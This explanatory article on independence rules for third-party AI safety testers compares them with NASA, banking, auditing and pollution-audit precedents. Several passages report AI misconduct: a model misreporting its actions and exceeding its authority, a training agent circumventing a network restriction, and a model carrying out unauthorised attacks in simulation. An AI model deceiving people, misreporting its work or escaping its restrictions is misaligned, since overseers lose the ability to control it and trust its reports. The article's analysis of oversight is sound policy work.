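# Independence requirements for third-party AI safety testers

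## What independence means in AI safety testing

Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models and decide whether to release them, increasingly let outside organisations test those models. Independence requirements are rules that set who may do this testing, which ties to the developer disqualify a tester, whom the tester reports to, and what happens to the findings. Some of these rules are law, while others are part of voluntary standards or contracts between testers and developers. They mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models that rank among the most capable of their time.

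In September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had to decide whether to go ahead with the October launch of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authority. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a conflicting commercial aim. OpenAI wanted a model that would persist when a task got hard, but persistence made it harder to keep the model within its permissions. The company shelved the launch.

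So in-house testers can deliver bad news, and a company can act on it. But OpenAI built the model, ran these tests, set the bar and stood to earn from a release. If the results had been good, a customer would have had reason to ask who ran the tests. The worry is a conflict of interest, meaning a tie of money, employment, ownership or relationship that could bias an evaluator's judgement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the developer's conflict structural. A developer competes on capability and speed while also judging when its system is too risky to release. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early.

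### Testing a model and auditing a company

A safety evaluation tests what harm a model could do and how well its safeguards hold. In the simplest kind, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, evaluators give the model dangerous or abusive requests and check whether it refuses, offers a safe alternative or complies. In red-teaming, they deliberately try to defeat the safeguards with role play, misleading instructions and repeated questions. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes more laborious methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It gives models software tools and sets them multi-step tasks, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. It also runs human studies, which measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet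 search.

This work gives a snapshot of one system's abilities and weaknesses. The institute considers the science too young to certify a model as safe. Users can later get more out of a model with better prompts, extra training or added software, so testers can't conclude that a model lacks an ability just because they didn't find it.

Test results matter most when they bear on a release decision, the developer's choice to launch, restrict, delay or drop a model. NIST, the US government's standards institute, asks organisations to determine whether a system's "development or deployment should proceed". A capability threshold is one way to tie that choice to a test. The AI Security Institute uses the term for an ability that signals potentially severe risk, can be tested for by evaluators, and should trigger particular protective steps. OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity is an example.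 In early September 2026 the company announced that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached it. Mint explains that this meant the model, with the right tools and access, could find new security holes and work out an attack without human help. Somebody has to judge whether a result falls above or below such a threshold, and their own interests can influence that judgement most when the result is close.

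Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can do harm even if it never reaches the public. They define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records and technologies to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it, "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power was used in training, and "assessment" for both.

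OpenAI provided an example on 20 September 2026. According to Mint, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Tests of a finished model's answers would not explain that delay, but an auditor could ask who received the alert and who had the authority to stop the run.

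### The ladder of separation

Policy writers often sort testers by their distance from the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes first-party developers, second-party contractors and third-party evaluators. CDT (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington policy group, grades assessments from low to high independence and puts self-assessment at the low end. A finer division has five rungs, with these usual arrangements:

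| Who tests | Who pays | Who directs the work | Where access comes from | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that built the model | Developer | Developer's product managers | Already has it | Developer |
| A separate internal team | Developer | Other managers in the same company | Company policy | Developer |
| A paid outside firm | Developer, through a fee | The firm, within its contract | The contract | Whichever side the contract names |
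| An outside body with its own funds | Donors or grant-makers | The body itself | The public product, or the developer's permission for more | The body, within any terms it accepted for access |
| A government institute | Taxpayers | Officials | An agreement with the developer, or a law | The government, within any such terms |

The second rung is ordinary management practice in the software industry. BSA, a software trade association, suggests splitting risk management between a product team, a compliance team and a governance team, so that each can review the others. NIST's *Audience* (2023) likewise treats it as best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify it.

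An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit it, according to participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which calls this an obvious caveat. A firm that helped design a safeguard, for example, would be assessing its own work even if it were formally separate from the developer.

A government institute does not depend on fees from developers, and it can use national security information that private testers lack. Mint reports that the British institute's tests found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. OpenAI's own staff later found the same broad failing, acting without permission, in GPT-6.1 Astra. Government institutes are the testers furthest from the developer, but their officials answer to politicians, and Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors free of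 political as well as commercial influence.

Embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, straddle several rungs.

### How a tester can depend on a developer

A highly independent tester can still need something from the company. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, say that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. Some of them work for evaluation organisations and so have a stake in the matter, but their list is useful because each item is a separate way for a company to influence testing.

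Money is the most familiar threat to a tester's independence. A fee gives the tester a reason to please the client, and a stronger one if the fee depends on the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out any reward contingent on findings and any other significant business with the developer. Donations can also create a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations, allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

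Management is the power to give a tester orders. It can come through ownership or board seats, and according to the forum's letter, a frontier company should neither own nor govern the organisations it embeds. Inside a company, the same issue depends on the reporting line, the chain of people a tester answers to and gives findings to. A test team that reports to the executive in charge of the launch must bring bad news to the person it hurts most. A team that reports to the board can at least take its findings to someone other than that executive.

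Developers can also influence testers less visibly, by controlling access. Outsiders can test a public product on their own, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or see its internal records, and the developer can decline to invite them again. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research to argue that people who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them. By the same reasoning, the paper classifies a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but free computing credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them at will.

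Staff ties to a developer include past jobs, shares, family and friends. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1's employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. He illustrates the danger with a hypothetical in which a developer offers an evaluator a much better-paid job during the evaluation. The example shows how a tie could influence an evaluator but isn't evidence that one has swayed a real report. A strict ban on ties would also shrink the pool of evaluators in a field with few qualified people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes excluding everyone with prior connections to a frontier developer as likely "both impractical and undesirable", and relies instead on disclosing and managing the ties.

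Independence also depends on who controls publication. Editorial control is the power to decide what an evaluation report says and whether it is published. Redaction, the removal of confidential material before publication, is a narrower power, but a developer that can call anything confidential has much of the power of editorial control. Terms from November 2026 between OpenAI and Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, show how a contract can allow redaction while limiting this risk. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's summary that OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

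### The minimum in NIST's framework, and the case for testing in-house

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework contains the plainest statement of a minimum standard of independence. NIST released this voluntary guide on 26 January 2023 (Winters and Fergusson, 2023, *Framing the Risk Management Framework*) and has since begun to revise it. MEASURE 1.3, reproduced in NIST's *Measure*, calls for regular assessments involving the organisation's own experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors".

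Because of the "and/or", a company can meet the item with its own employees, provided they did not build the system. The sentence does not cover who pays the assessors, who manages them or who may publish. MEASURE 1.3 also mentions consulting people outside the development team, including users and affected communities, but only as the organisation's own risk tolerance requires. In the accompanying suggested actions, NIST goes somewhat further and advises organisations to use separate testing teams, examine whether testers have incentives to identify risks, and check that testers have enough independence, standing and resources. Together, these provisions describe a well-run version of the second rung.

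Internal evaluation may reasonably be enough, at least for many systems. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, considered this argument after collecting public comments on AI accountability. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) acknowledges that a company's own assessors benefit from access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluation was more mature and robust than independent evaluation at the time. Keeping the results private may also help. BSA had told the agency that mandatory publication would lead companies to examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. BSA's members have an interest in this argument because they would bear the burden of disclosure, but it is still reasonable, since people write more frankly for colleagues than for the press.

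NTIA still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient, and added that independent evaluation had proved necessary in other fields. Companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. They often keep the results private, which can encourage frankness but gives the public nothing to rely on. The effect of an internal finding also depends on how it is communicated within the company and how much management cares.

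NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) favors using both internal and external evaluation. It treats internal assessments as something for outsiders to check, to the extent that companies share them, and says that external evaluation may be necessary for the riskiest systems. NTIA's list of what an audit should cover includes whether the company has an internal reviewer who has enough power and took no direct part in developing or operating the system.

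### Skill, access and time

A tester with no ties to a developer may not know how to test its model. Adan and colleagues define an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. They add two other conditions: the capability to run and repeat the tests, and institutions stable enough to keep assessing over time. They consider all three necessary.

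In 2025, several national AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record does not show Kenya running any models. Kenya had no frontier developer to protect, and its staff are credited as co-authors of the report, but the record does not show whether they could have repeated the evaluation on their own.

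Lack of access is the most common shortfall. Brundage and colleagues write that company insiders know a great deal but lack credibility, while third parties may be free of conflicts of interest but often cannot see enough to assess the risk. For good testing, the AI Security Institute's evaluators want a version of the model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, the means to train the model further, and regular technical discussions with the staff who know it best. Most of this can come only from the developer. A tester limited to the public product will mostly measure the safeguards and may learn little about the model's underlying abilities.

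Independence also depends on having enough time, which is easier to overlook because a short deadline looks like a scheduling matter. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of "razor-thin" turnaround times that hinder confident outside assessment. The AI Security Institute says its quickest automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and give low confidence that they have found a model's most advanced abilities. Tests with manual effort take one to two weeks, and full red-teaming by experts can take several. An evaluator that receives a model four days before launch can run little more than the automated tests, even if it has no financial conflicts of interest.

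## What auditing, software engineering and banking had learned before AI

Engineers, accountants and bank supervisors had to decide whose checks to trust long before anyone tested a chatbot for dangerous abilities. They reached similar views about builders who test their own products, but chose different remedies. Some of the best evidence on which remedies work comes from a trial in western India of pollution auditors whose clients were mostly textile plants.

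### Why builders make poor testers of their own work

Builders constantly test their own work, and they should, because they can often fix a fault fastest. But relying on those tests alone is a mistake, because someone who has misread a specification tends to repeat the misreading in the test. Suppose a specification gives altitude in metres and the programmer thinks it is in feet. Her program and her test will both use feet, so the program will pass. A colleague who reads the specification independently has a fair chance of catching the error.

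NASA learned from the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station that examining large systems with new tools and perspectives reveals new faults, some of which could endanger a crew. Problems turned up in both well into operations, even though NASA's best systems engineers and developers had worked on them.

A builder also has a stake in the result, because a failed test can mean months of extra work or an awkward conversation with a customer. This can affect small judgements, such as whether to treat an odd reading as a fault or a fluke.

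Testing comes late in many software projects, so earlier delays leave less time for it. In *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, Arthur and Nance (2000) write that a company's own quality-assurance team and its developers answer, at some level, to the same manager, who wants good software but also has to deliver it on time and within budget. When those aims conflict, they argue, the quality team has very little influence. They cite a survey in which an IT professional admitted going ahead with decisions despite knowing they were wrong. Arthur and Nance advocate outside testing, but the conflict they describe can arise without anyone being dishonest.

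These problems need different solutions. A new reader may catch the misread specification, but can't do much about the deadline if they report to the same manager.

### Independent verification at NASA

In January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. In 1993 NASA established its Independent Verification and Validation Program, which it traces to recommendations from the presidential commission on the accident and from the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body.

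Verification means checking that the product of each development step meets the requirements set by earlier steps. Validation means running the software and comparing the results with the specification. Either counts as independent when someone other than the developer does it. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) complained of numerous competing definitions of these terms in the industry and said that new terms coined by NASA had added to the confusion.

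The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, describes independence more exactly in its standard IEEE 1012. The current edition, IEEE (2025), covers whole systems and hardware as well as software. Arthur and Nance reproduce the 1998 edition's rules on technical, managerial and financial independence.

Technical independence requires testers who took no part in developing the software and who work out for themselves what the problem is and how the system solves it. A tester who simply accepts the developers' explanation could repeat their mistakes.

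Managerial independence requires testers to belong to an organisation separate from both the developers and the managers of the programme. The testers choose which parts of the system to examine, which methods to use and when to do the work. They must also be able to report their findings to programme management without restrictions or pressure from the development group.

Testers are financially independent only if an organisation outside the development group controls the testing budget. Otherwise, if money runs short, the development group could spend the testers' funds on something else and leave them unable to finish before delivery.

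A company can easily have one kind of independence without the others. Employees who didn't build a system can review it with technical independence, which is about as much as NIST's framework requires, while still sharing the project's manager and budget. IEEE 1012 recognises several forms of independent review, but only the "classical" form, done by a fully separate organisation, has technical, managerial and financial independence. The standard generally calls for this form on critical systems, where a failure could cause deaths, loss of the mission or serious social or financial damage.

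NASA uses the same three parameters, though it took years to reach its present arrangements. According to a NASA timeline (2014), the programme began under the headquarters safety office. It moved in 1996 to Ames Research Center, where it focused on research, and in 2000 to Goddard Space Flight Center, where it turned to applied work. In 2003 NASA began to fund it from a corporate account for general and administrative costs. A project manager can't use that account to cover an overrun, and gains less by cutting the testing.

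NASA also limits a project's freedom to decide whether it needs outside testing. *SWE-141*, a rule in the agency's software requirements, requires the programme manager to ensure independent testing for all projects in NASA's top category, for projects in the next category that fall in either of the two strictest payload risk classes, and for any others that the head of a mission directorate selects. The agency's safety chief considers requests to relax the rule. NASA says it has this safeguard because some projects underestimate their software risks or cut back the testing to save time and money.

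A mandate can still miss projects if nobody keeps track of them. In 1999, NASA's senior managers ordered independent testing for all the agency's software. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) found that NASA had not effectively ensured that all the relevant projects were even assessed for the level of testing they needed. NASA had not provided a complete list of those projects.

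Arthur and Nance collect evidence that independent testing is worth the money. One estimate of the extra cost is 10 to 18 per cent of the cost of development. An earlier study by Arthur and others found that independent testers detected errors a full development phase sooner, which halved the effort of removing them. A 1981 study by Radatz estimated that testing saved 92 to 180 per cent of its own cost if it began with the requirements, but only 20 to 28 per cent if it began at the coding phase. These figures are weaker than they look. Arthur's study compared two development efforts, which may have differed in many ways besides the independence of their testers. Starting early is still plausibly better, because a mistake in the requirements affects all the later work.

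NASA's arrangement also benefits from the fact that NASA is the customer for much of its software. Arthur and Nance want the tester to owe allegiance only to the customer, and NASA has a strong reason to pay for testing that finds problems because it will have to fly what the developers deliver. By contrast, an AI developer that hires a tester both builds the product and pays for the test, while many of the people exposed to the risk are not party to the contract.

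### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use quantitative models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. A bad model can lose a bank a lot of money, and the people who build it, or whose business depends on it, may not want to find its faults. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, built around "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who could find a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depended on those people's incentives, competence and influence.

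Influence, which the banking approach requires, is a useful addition to the list in IEEE 1012. Under that approach, a challenge is effective only if it can change the model. A reviewer may have her own budget and report freely to management, but management may still not act on her findings.

On 17 April 2026, three bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) also lists a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring among the withdrawn documents.

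The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of effective challenge, which means that reviewers should have relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But the issuing agencies describe these as sound principles and say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from them. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

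The new text also puts less weight on separate departments. The agencies say that the quality of validation, the review of whether a model works as expected, depends on its rigour rather than on the bank's organisational structure. They still warn about conflicting incentives between the groups that develop and validate models. Their view of structure is partly right, since an independent department can do shallow work, but outsiders can check reporting lines much more easily than they can judge the rigour of a review they never see.

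Validation generally comes before a bank first uses a model. If an urgent business need makes the bank use it sooner, the agencies advise the bank to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to consider controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This is a modest version of a release rule, because the business can override the testers' timetable.

None of this directly settles how banks should check a chatbot. The Federal Reserve and its partners excluded generative AI (which produces text and other content) and agentic AI (which can carry out tasks) from the guidance because both are new and changing fast. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the agencies plan a formal request for information about them.

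### Enron, Sarbanes-Oxley and the client who pays

NASA's and the banks' arrangements mostly cover checks an organisation commissions for its own use. A financial audit is also meant to serve outsiders, especially investors, so it is a closer precedent for public claims about AI safety. Auditing also shows that hiring another firm doesn't by itself create much independence.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe the best-known case of a conflict of interest in auditing in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company, while earning millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, they write, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Thousands of people lost jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed in 2001. This one case can't establish that the consulting fees were decisive, because Enron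 also paid for the audit itself, so Andersen would have had a reason to keep its client happy even without the consulting work.

Section 201 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to public companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and outsourced internal auditing. Firms can still sell these clients tax advice with advance approval. To limit familiarity between auditors and clients, section 203 requires the lead partner and the reviewing partner to rotate off a client after five consecutive years, although the firm itself can stay. Under section 206, a firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. This cooling-off period makes it harder for an auditor to move straight into a senior job with the client.

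Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committee, a group of independent directors on the company's board, to appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The finance chief, whose accounts the auditor examines, no longer has the formal power to hire or dismiss the auditor. Congress also placed auditors under a private, nonprofit body that can investigate and fine them.

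The client still pays the auditor, though. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

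Studies of credit ratings offer some evidence that it matters who pays the assessor. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang, also cited there, found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team. Neither study was an experiment, but the results are what one would expect if commercial ties biased judgements.

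### Bias without dishonesty

According to Duflo and colleagues' summary of their work, the psychologists Max Bazerman and Don Moore and the economist George Loewenstein think that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. They see this as a deeper problem than the one much of the law on auditors seems to assume, which is that auditors know the right answer and may be tempted to hide it.

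*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether conflicts of interest bias people's judgement. The researchers asked people to value a company while acting for either the buyer or the seller. The participants' valuations favoured the side they represented. To check whether this was only loyalty, the researchers also asked for private judgements and rewarded accuracy. The bias remained, which suggests that the participants believed their own skewed figures.

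A laboratory exercise leaves out things that might restrain a professional auditor, such as a licence and a reputation. But if the finding holds outside the laboratory, disclosing a conflict of interest or promising to be objective won't remove the bias, because the auditor already feels objective. Avoiding the conflict would be safer. The bias should also be worst where the evidence is ambiguous, since a plain number leaves less room for interpretation.

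### The Gujarat trial

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. An auditor visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plant hired the auditor and paid the fee.

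The rules included several safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, a stricter rotation rule than Sarbanes-Oxley's. The regulator could also decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

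The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers had randomly assigned them to two groups:

| | Control: 240 plants | Treatment: 233 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool that the researchers had raised |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in 2009; 35,000 to 52,500 in 2010, depending on accuracy |
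| Back-checks | One unannounced round late in the second year, with no effect on pay | A random 20 per cent of readings, throughout the trial |

For a back-check, staff from an engineering college visited the plant without warning and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the treatment group, half of these visits came within ten days of the audit. The colleges were not eligible to audit these plants, so they weren't competing with the auditors for work. In the second year the researchers tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

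In the control group, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73 per cent of the readings fell just below it, between 75 and 100 per cent of the permitted level. When the colleges measured the same plants, only 19 per cent of readings fell in that band and 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

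The new arrangement cut those false reports by about 80 per cent but did not end them. In the treatment group, 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. Recruiting better auditors doesn't fully explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was less likely to report a plant as compliant when the researchers had assigned the firm than when the plant had hired it.

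About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment plants than at the control plants, a moderate drop relative to how widely readings vary. Nearly all of this came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

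The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up. The way the regulator enforced the limits helps explain why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit.

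The trial can't show which part of the treatment produced the effect. Every plant in the treatment group got the random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks together, and all of them got the accuracy bonus in the second year. The sample was too small to test each part in its own group. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would do much alone. If plants can still pick their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks the readings. And an auditor whose readings nobody checks can keep a higher fee, or share it with the plant, without changing how they audit.

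There are some clues about the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it compares periods rather than random groups. There is also tentative evidence that auditors in the control group became more accurate after a back-check. The Gujarat trial therefore can't prove that a central pool alone makes auditors honest, because it tested the pool together with surprise inspections.

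### How much carries over to AI

Several AI proposals borrow from these fields. Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay assessors, and Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American accounting body. It is fairly easy to see how a fund would work, but back-checks are harder to copy.

In Gujarat, a technician could return to the same chimney with the same kind of equipment and take a reading that was treated as the true value. Parts of an AI evaluation can be rechecked in a similar way. A second team can rerun an automated test on the same version of a model and see whether it gets the reported score. It can also confirm from the records that the first team ran the tests it described. These checks would catch fabricated results, the main problem in Gujarat.

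But a decision about release depends on what the model could do if misused, and there is no agreed correct measurement of that. A second team can expose a dangerous ability that the first one missed, but if it finds nothing either, the model may still have one. A back-check also can't easily settle whether an evaluator chose too gentle a test, stopped too early or interpreted a borderline result too generously. Moore and his colleagues would expect unconscious bias in ambiguous judgements like these.

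The accuracy bonus has the same problem, because there is no known figure to score the evaluator against. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team would give them a reason to predict that team's answer instead of trusting their own findings.

Brundage and colleagues point out that even a sound audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. A second team would need access to a preserved copy of the original system to know whether it was checking the evaluator's work or testing a different product. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance and consider the upper two not yet feasible, both technically and organisationally. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

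The shortage of qualified people also makes independent back-checks harder to arrange in AI. In the second year of the Gujarat trial, 34 audit firms worked on the plants, and more auditors wanted places in the treatment group than the researchers could use. For AI, Brundage and colleagues list growing the auditing field quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges. In such a small field, the person who back-checks an evaluation may well be the evaluator's competitor or former colleague, whereas the engineering colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat had no such stake.

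Random assignment is also less attractive when an evaluator needs a long time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in financial audits, where a new auditor has to learn the client's books, and suggested assignments of more than a year. Longer assignments would save effort but give the auditor more time to get used to the client's point of view. Sarbanes-Oxley's five-year limit for audit partners is one compromise.

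Finally, the Gujarat auditors measured against legal limits, and their reports went to a regulator that could shut a plant down. A developer that faces no comparable limit or penalty can receive an honest report and release the model anyway. The evaluator's influence therefore depends on who else sees the findings, including the company's board, and what they can do about them.

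## Testing at the companies' invitation: their own triggers and terms, 2022 to 2026

No law required OpenAI to let outsiders test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The company began recruiting outside specialists in August 2022 to probe early versions of the model. It also gave access to the Alignment Research Center, a Californian nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, now one of the best-known third-party evaluators. In preliminary experiments, the team found that GPT-4 could not gather money and computing power, copy itself to other machines or resist shutdown. But the testers could not train the model further, and they never had access to the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged was better at some of the relevant skills.

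OpenAI has arranged outside tests of early versions of its models ever since, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company still decides whom to invite, which version testers get and how long they have.

### Early promises and the government institutes

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their systems before release and that independent experts would do part of the testing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". Neither promise set a minimum testing period or a penalty for breaking it.

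The White House promise and the Seoul commitment now matter mostly as history. The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which is where companies now explain when they will call in outsiders. A newer counterpart to the White House promise, the Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, is also voluntary. OpenAI agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

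Governments needed the companies' consent too. Britain founded its AI safety institute in November 2023. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, and the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model that year. Each government has since renamed its institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

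The testing has continued under the new names and in some respects gone deeper. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, the filters that screen what users ask and what a model answers. The companies also shared details of known weaknesses.

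### What sets off an outside test

Anthropic has the most specific written trigger. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report, which sets out its argument and evidence about how much risk its models pose. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic "will complete a full external review process" if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted" in its public version.

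Anthropic's models count as "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes either that they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is automating the research. A report counts as significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions.

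Anthropic seems to reason that an outsider should read what the public can't. But a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon does not trigger a review unless it also passes the research test. A highly capable model does not trigger one either if Anthropic publishes its report on the model almost in full. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable.

In version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, Anthropic (2026) allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects part of Anthropic's board, to request an external review of any risk report even when these conditions are not met. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic makes a weaker promise about outside tests of the models themselves, which it will report "as appropriate".

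Reviewers need to know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Their terms are fairly generous. They receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Apart from confidential details, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

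The timing is less favourable because the executives may already have acted by the time reviewers comment. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report and any release plans before sending the report to the board and the trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of that step, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback on drafts and hopes eventually to finish the full review before the board sees the report. It calls the practice an experiment. About once a year, it also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe.

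OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, is looser. When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it also considers evidence such as "resource-intensive third party evaluations". When it documents why the remaining risk is acceptable, it draws on outside experts "as available and appropriate". Neither passage ties outside testing to a particular result or type of release.

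OpenAI has a second document for the most severe risks, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. By August 2026 the company was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In practice, OpenAI does bring in testers when a model nears a threshold. As GPT-6 Astra neared the critical level for cybersecurity, the company announced that government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" would test it.

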